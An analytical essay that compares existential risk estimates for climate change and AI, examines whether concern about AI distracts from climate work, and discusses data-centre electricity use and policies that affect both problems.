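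Still, the lack of research is a reason to study collapse, not evidence that it is likely, and Kemp and colleagues did not estimate its probability. Scientists also haven't neglected every kind of bad outcome, since many have based studies on the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5.

Some of the evidence on Ord's third question has got worse. Between its last two assessments, the IPCC lowered the temperatures at which it expects several kinds of severe harm, in some cases by about a degree. When a reader raised this after Ord's talk, Ord agreed that it looked like a serious change for the worse and that "mixed" might better summarise the climate news. The IPCC's chart of these harms assumes little adaptation, so it probably exaggerates them somewhat. But a world heading for 2.8°C may still suffer as much damage as scientists once expected from a hotter one.

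Economists' estimates have a related weakness. Many multiply a rise in temperature by its past effect on output, and leave out war, mass migration and the failure of states because nobody knows how to model them. Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries criticised this practice in *Planetary Solvency* (2025), written with scientists at the University of Exeter. Actuaries start by estimating how likely an insurer is to be ruined, and the institute wanted governments to assess climate risk in the same way. It warned that the world economy could lose half its output between 2070 and 2090 without prompt action. In its most extreme case, with warming of 3°C or more by 2050, it considered more than four billion deaths possible.

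The method is sensible, and an average loss is a poor guide to the chance of ruin. But the most extreme case is hard to reconcile with the newest scenarios. Hausfather's high scenario doesn't reach 3°C until the 2080s, and the medium one reaches 2°C only around 2050. The death toll is also a judgement about how badly societies would cope, which climate models can't provide. Even four billion deaths would leave roughly half of humanity alive, and that would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors couldn't rebuild.

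### War and other indirect routes

Most people who take the existential risk from climate change seriously think of it as a risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe from other causes more likely. For instance, drought might worsen the dispute over Kashmir between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. Governments might try to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, then fight over whether this had caused droughts. Large numbers of refugees and widespread grievances might also make it harder for countries to agree on anything, including how to control engineered diseases or AI.

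80,000 Hours puts this indirect contribution at about 1 in 10,000. It took its figure of 1 in 1,000,000 for the direct risk and guessed that the indirect risk is at most a few orders of magnitude higher. In 2022 it guessed 1 in 10,000 for the direct risk and 1 in 1,000 for the indirect risk, a multiplier of only ten. Neither multiplier is well supported. Whether the planet could become too hot for human life has almost no bearing on whether a water shortage could start a nuclear war, so a tiny estimate of the direct risk is not a good reason to lower the estimate of the indirect risk. The older figure of 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable upper guess, and a higher one is defensible.

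Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk was about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to reach an estimate above 1 in 1,000. He argues that the risk is low because the most likely causes of war between great powers have little to do with climate. The United States and China might fight over Taiwan, or because a rising power is overtaking an established one, or because one of them mistakes a false alarm for a nuclear attack. Researchers have linked climate change to riots and civil conflict, mostly in places that were already unstable, but there is very little evidence that it causes wars between states. However, this evidence is limited because it all comes from a world that has warmed by less than 1.5°C.

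80,000 Hours also points out that climate change isn't the only risk factor. A pandemic can raise tensions between countries too, and an engineered one might kill everyone directly. Climate change could still rank first because of its indirect risk if it worsens other dangers so much more than pandemics and other risk factors do that this makes up for its small direct risk, but nobody has shown that it does.

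### Bill Gates and his critics

In October 2025, shortly before the UN climate summit in Brazil, Bill Gates published a memo called "Three Tough Truths About Climate". He wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, particularly for people in the poorest countries, but would not lead to humanity's demise. He concluded that governments and donors should judge their efforts by how much they improve lives, and should put more weight on poverty and disease.

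Few of the climate scientists who answered Gates predicted extinction. Many complained that he was refuting a claim scientists don't make, and that he had set up a false choice, since warming makes both poverty and disease worse. Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania said Gates had it backwards, because the climate crisis is the greatest threat developing countries face. Gates was right that climate change isn't an existential threat in the technical sense, and his critics were largely right that this doesn't settle how much to spend on climate. The public may need to hear the first point more than scientists do. In a 2021 survey cited by 80,000 Hours, 56 percent of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries agreed that "humanity is doomed".

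### Comparing the numbers

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change, a ratio of 100 to 1. The table shows how that ratio changes when other people's estimates replace his. For AI, it uses Ord's estimate, the 5 percent median from the survey of AI researchers, and the 0.12 percent from the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics.

80,000 Hours currently guesses that the existential risk from climate change is 1 in 10,000, and Ord's guess is 1 in 1,000. Pessimists about climate rarely publish a probability, so the last two columns use hypothetical figures. For the risk to be 1 in 500, warming would have to cause a tenth of the risk that Ord attributes to great-power war, and for it to be 1 in 100, warming would have to cause nearly all of it.

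| Risk from AI | Climate 1 in 10,000 | Climate 1 in 1,000 | Climate 1 in 500 | Climate 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | AI 1,000 times higher | AI 100 times higher | AI 50 times higher | AI 10 times higher |
| 5% | AI 500 times higher | AI 50 times higher | AI 25 times higher | AI 5 times higher |
| 0.12% | AI 12 times higher | About equal | Climate 1.7 times higher | Climate 8 times higher |

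These figures don't measure exactly the same thing. For example, the question put to AI researchers had no end date, and 80,000 Hours estimated only the risk of extinction. But the figures are good enough for comparing orders of magnitude.

Even if the existential risk from climate change were 1 in 100, it would be smaller than the risk from AI unless the estimate for AI also fell a long way. If we keep Ord's even chance of smarter-than-human AI this century, his 20 percent chance that we then lose control would have to drop to 2 percent to match climate change at 1 in 100, or to 0.2 percent to match it at 1 in 1,000.

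If warming also made AI harder to control, and this accounted for just 1 percent of Ord's estimate of AI risk, his figure for climate change would double. That would give people who worry about AI a reason to care more about the climate. But this contribution alone can't make climate change the larger risk, because it can't exceed the AI risk it is part of.

Scepticism about AI can be enough by itself to rank climate change as the greater risk. If "minuscule" means 1 in 100,000, climate change is ahead on every figure in the table except Halstead's, where the two are level. If the risk from AI is 0.12 percent, however, climate change is ahead only for someone who is also pessimistic about climate, and few forecasters seem to combine that pessimism with scepticism about AI. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave lower odds than the specialists for extinction by nuclear war and engineered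 diseases as well as by AI. Hattiangadi and colleagues do combine the two views, but they mostly assert their pessimism about climate, while they argue at length for their scepticism about AI.

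## Whether concern about AI takes from work on climate

The claim that fear of AI distracts from climate change is true only if climate work has lost attention, money or political effort, and if fear of AI, rather than a war, an election or the AI boom itself, caused the loss.

No study appears to have tested directly whether concern about AI takes from work on climate. Researchers have looked at a related claim, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows how easily people can get the cause wrong. Some critics blame talk of extinction for the hype and investment around AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then made people worry about extinction.

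### Attention

The best experiments are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They surveyed 10,800 people online in the United States and Britain in three rounds between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Across the three rounds, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

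The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction regardless of what they had read. One result fit the distraction claim, as people in the second round who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third round.

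These results count against the idea that a frightening headline pushes other worries out of people's minds. They are weaker evidence about climate, which the experiments were not designed to test. A headline about rogue AI may remind readers of other things they dislike about AI, but it won't remind them of climate change. A few minutes of reading is also very different from three years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants how important other societal issues were, which could come close to testing whether concern about AI displaces concern about climate. Their article doesn't report the results for that question, but the data are public, so others could analyze them.

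Institutions may behave differently from survey participants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In 2023, when extinction first got wide coverage, attention to AI's other harms seems to have largely held up. Google searches for researchers and organisations in AI ethics mostly held steady or rose. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, 1.33 million dollars over three years, more than twice its 2021 grant. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But three of the four roundtables about risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November dealt with extinction or related dangers, so one subject can crowd out others when the agenda is short.

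Concern about one AI problem may well help efforts on another, because both involve the same companies and regulators. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people should generally presume claims of distraction are false. That presumption is weaker for climate, since AI might draw attention away from unrelated subjects.

However, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, warnings of extinction from AI are unlikely to have drawn many supporters away from the climate movement. Polls that ask people to rank the two threats can't settle whether one worry displaced the other, because they only measure which one worries people more at a given moment.

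### Political effort

Climate policy has lost momentum, so part of the distraction claim is true, but the slowdown began too early for concern about AI to have started it. The five-year stall that Climate Action Tracker describes began around 2021, two years before the statement on AI extinction risk.

Other events have affected work on climate much more obviously than concern about AI has. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, calls this year's crisis over the Strait of Hormuz the largest energy shock in history. Many governments have responded by treating electrification as a matter of national security. The agency's director, Fatih Birol, said the crisis was "turbocharging" electrification, even though November's UN climate talks in Turkey failed to agree on a target for it. Fear of AI could still have taken some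 hours of ministers' time away from climate, but none of this evidence would show a loss that small.

### Money and people

Climate receives far more money than AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to stop AI from causing a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, from October 2024, cites an estimate that the world spends 1.265 trillion dollars a year on climate, nearly double the 640 billion of 2019/20. Spending on AI safety is harder to measure, partly because much of the work happens inside companies that don't report it separately. But even if AI safety received 10 billion dollars a year, all of it taken from climate budgets, climate finance would be less than 1 percent smaller.

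This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the climate total includes commercial investment in things like solar farms, which earn a return. Climate research and campaigning get far less. Any loss to climate work is most likely to come from foundations that support both causes, since they could have moved money from one to the other.

Staffing is harder to compare. 80,000 Hours gives only a broad range for the problems on its list, from hundreds of people to tens of thousands. It says that about a decade earlier, hardly anyone worked on AI safety.

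If AI is taking money from climate work, the AI industry is a more likely cause than concern about AI. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the capital spending of five technology companies passed 400 billion dollars in 2025 and should rise by another 75 percent in 2026. That is more than the world invests in producing oil and gas. Money invested in data centres can't also go into wind farms, though some of the companies' spending pays for clean power. Warnings about extinction did not create this boom, and many of the people who give them want to slow it down.

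### Where one more person does most good

80,000 Hours openly tries to steer people towards some problems rather than others. It asks where one more person would do the most good, given what the rest of society is doing. It considers a problem pressing if it is large, extra work on it makes a difference, and it is neglected, meaning that few people and little money go to it for its size. In October 2024 the charity moved climate change out of its top category and into "other pressing problems", alongside global health. In the same update it moved factory farming into the top category, partly because the world spends only about 410 million dollars a year on that problem.

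The argument from neglectedness is that the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities, so the 100,000th person usually adds less than the hundredth. Suppose, as a simple model, that each doubling of spending buys the same amount of progress on a problem. The value of one more dollar is then proportional to the problem's importance divided by the money it already gets. If climate gets 1.265 trillion dollars and AI safety gets 10 billion, climate has to be about 126 times as important for the next dollar to do as much good there as in AI safety. On this model, someone who thinks climate change is ten times as important as AI could still advise a graduate to work on AI.

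The model probably undervalues work on climate. A new wind farm can replace about as much coal power as the last one did, at least until the grid can't absorb more wind power. Spending can also make later spending more effective. Germany's subsidies, for example, created a mass market for solar power and helped cut the cost of solar modules by 92 percent between 2000 and 2020. 80,000 Hours agrees that progress is easier on climate than on AI safety, because anyone can measure emissions and see which policies work. But it decided that this did not outweigh the differences in funding and in the risk of extinction.

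Many climate advocates find it absurd to call their problem well funded. The IPCC has called for three to six times the current level of funding, and Evans reports that the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming, although carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. 80,000 Hours accepts that climate should get more money than it does. It argues only that a problem can get a fifth of what it needs and still be far less neglected than another. This answers the objection about funding, but the charity also expected in 2024 that progress on climate would continue, and projections of warming have since stopped improving. It had warned that a Donald Trump victory could slow American climate policy, and argued that climate would remain much better funded than its top problems even after a significant slowdown, which still looks right.

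The climate grantmaker Johannes Ackva gave 80,000 Hours another reason for young people to choose a field other than climate. Governments and companies may largely determine the path of emissions within 10 to 15 years, before someone starting out now reaches the most useful part of a career. But if AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, a newcomer to AI safety has even less time.

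So this advice does divert some graduates from climate work, and it is meant to. Those graduates are probably few compared with everyone who works on climate. The charity doesn't ask people already in climate work to leave, and it still advertises climate jobs.

### People who worry about both

Some prominent climate advocates don't see a conflict. Bill McKibben, who doubts that the world needs AI to fix the climate, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, as did Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University known for his work on nuclear winter. The Elders, a group of former heads of government and other public figures that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007, campaign on climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. In a February 2024 open letter, they and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, asked world leaders to finance the move away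 from fossil fuels and to build international governance for AI. Gilardi drew a similar lesson from his experiments, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the debate about AI's present and future risks "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

These examples show that a person can hold both concerns, which few critics would deny. But Richards and colleagues' complaint was about institutions, and running two campaigns takes far more time and money than signing two statements. The Elders have one budget to divide among four threats, and a parliament that spends a month on an AI bill has a month less for everything else.

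A month spent on AI could displace work on tax or transport rather than climate, and energy ministries usually have their own staff and bills. The two causes compete most directly where the same people choose between them, such as at a general-purpose foundation, on a newspaper's front page or at a summit of world leaders.

### Electricity and emissions

AI's use of energy connects the two problems physically. The IEA's main figures are these:

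| What the IEA estimates | Size | Year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity used by data centres | 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) | 2025 |
| The same | 950 TWh, about 3% of world demand | 2030 |
| Emissions from data centres | About 350 million tonnes, about 2% of the electricity sector's | 2035 |
| Extra energy demand if AI speeds up economic growth | 1–4% of world demand | 2035 |
| Energy that proven uses of AI could save | 13 exajoules, 3% of world consumption | 2035 |

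The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026) puts world electricity use at 28,600 TWh in 2025, so data centres used about 1.7 percent of it. Hattiangadi and colleagues warned that AI was on track to use 3 percent of the world's energy by 2030. The IEA's 3 percent is a share of electricity, which is only part of all energy, and it covers all data centres, including those not used for AI.

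The growth in data centres' electricity use is more worrying than the total. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that demand from data centres rose by 17 percent that year, and demand from those focused on AI rose faster, while world electricity demand rose by 3 percent. Data centres therefore accounted for roughly 8 percent of the growth in world demand. The energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but people keep finding uses that need more energy. Generating a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

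Technology companies signed about 40 percent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, and their interest in small nuclear reactors may help bring those to market. But some developers, mostly in the United States, plan to run gas plants on site rather than keep waiting for a grid connection. The IEA expects such plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

AI could also cut emissions, for example by running factories and power grids more efficiently. The possible saving of 13 exajoules is nearly four times the electricity data centres will use in 2030. But it depends on companies adopting the technology, and the energy firms the IEA surveyed named a lack of digital skills as their biggest obstacle. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that adoption is not keeping up with AI's demand for power. Faster economic growth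 could also cancel the whole saving. On these figures, nobody can say with confidence whether AI will raise or lower emissions over the next decade.

Data centres have a modest effect on emissions. Electricity generation produces around 40 percent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, so if data centres account for 2 percent of the electricity sector's emissions, they account for a little under 1 percent of the total. That is enough to justify running them on clean power, but it hardly changes the chance that warming ends civilisation. The IEA's projections don't allow for AI that transforms the whole economy within a few years, which could make emissions much higher or much lower.

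### Policies that affect both

People worried about climate change and people worried about extinction from AI could most obviously work together on limits to data centres. A cap on the total number of data centres, or on their total power use, would slow both the growth of emissions and the training of more powerful AI. Local bans are less useful for either purpose, because a company can build elsewhere, perhaps on a grid that burns more coal or in a country that supervises AI less closely. The IEA finds that shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections already make the fastest growth in data centres less likely in the next few years.

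Other policies divide the two groups. A rule that data centres must run on new clean power helps the climate but doesn't make AI safer. Quicker permits and grid connections, which the IEA recommends, would help wind and solar farms open sooner, but would also help AI companies expand sooner. Someone who thinks AI could escape human control within a few years might reasonably oppose these reforms, which most climate groups want.

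A long pause in AI development would create the opposite conflict. It would slow the growth in electricity demand and give safety researchers more time, but it would also delay any help that more advanced AI could give with the climate and remove some of the most eager customers for new nuclear and geothermal power. The efficiency savings in the IEA's estimate would mostly remain, because they come from uses of AI that already exist.
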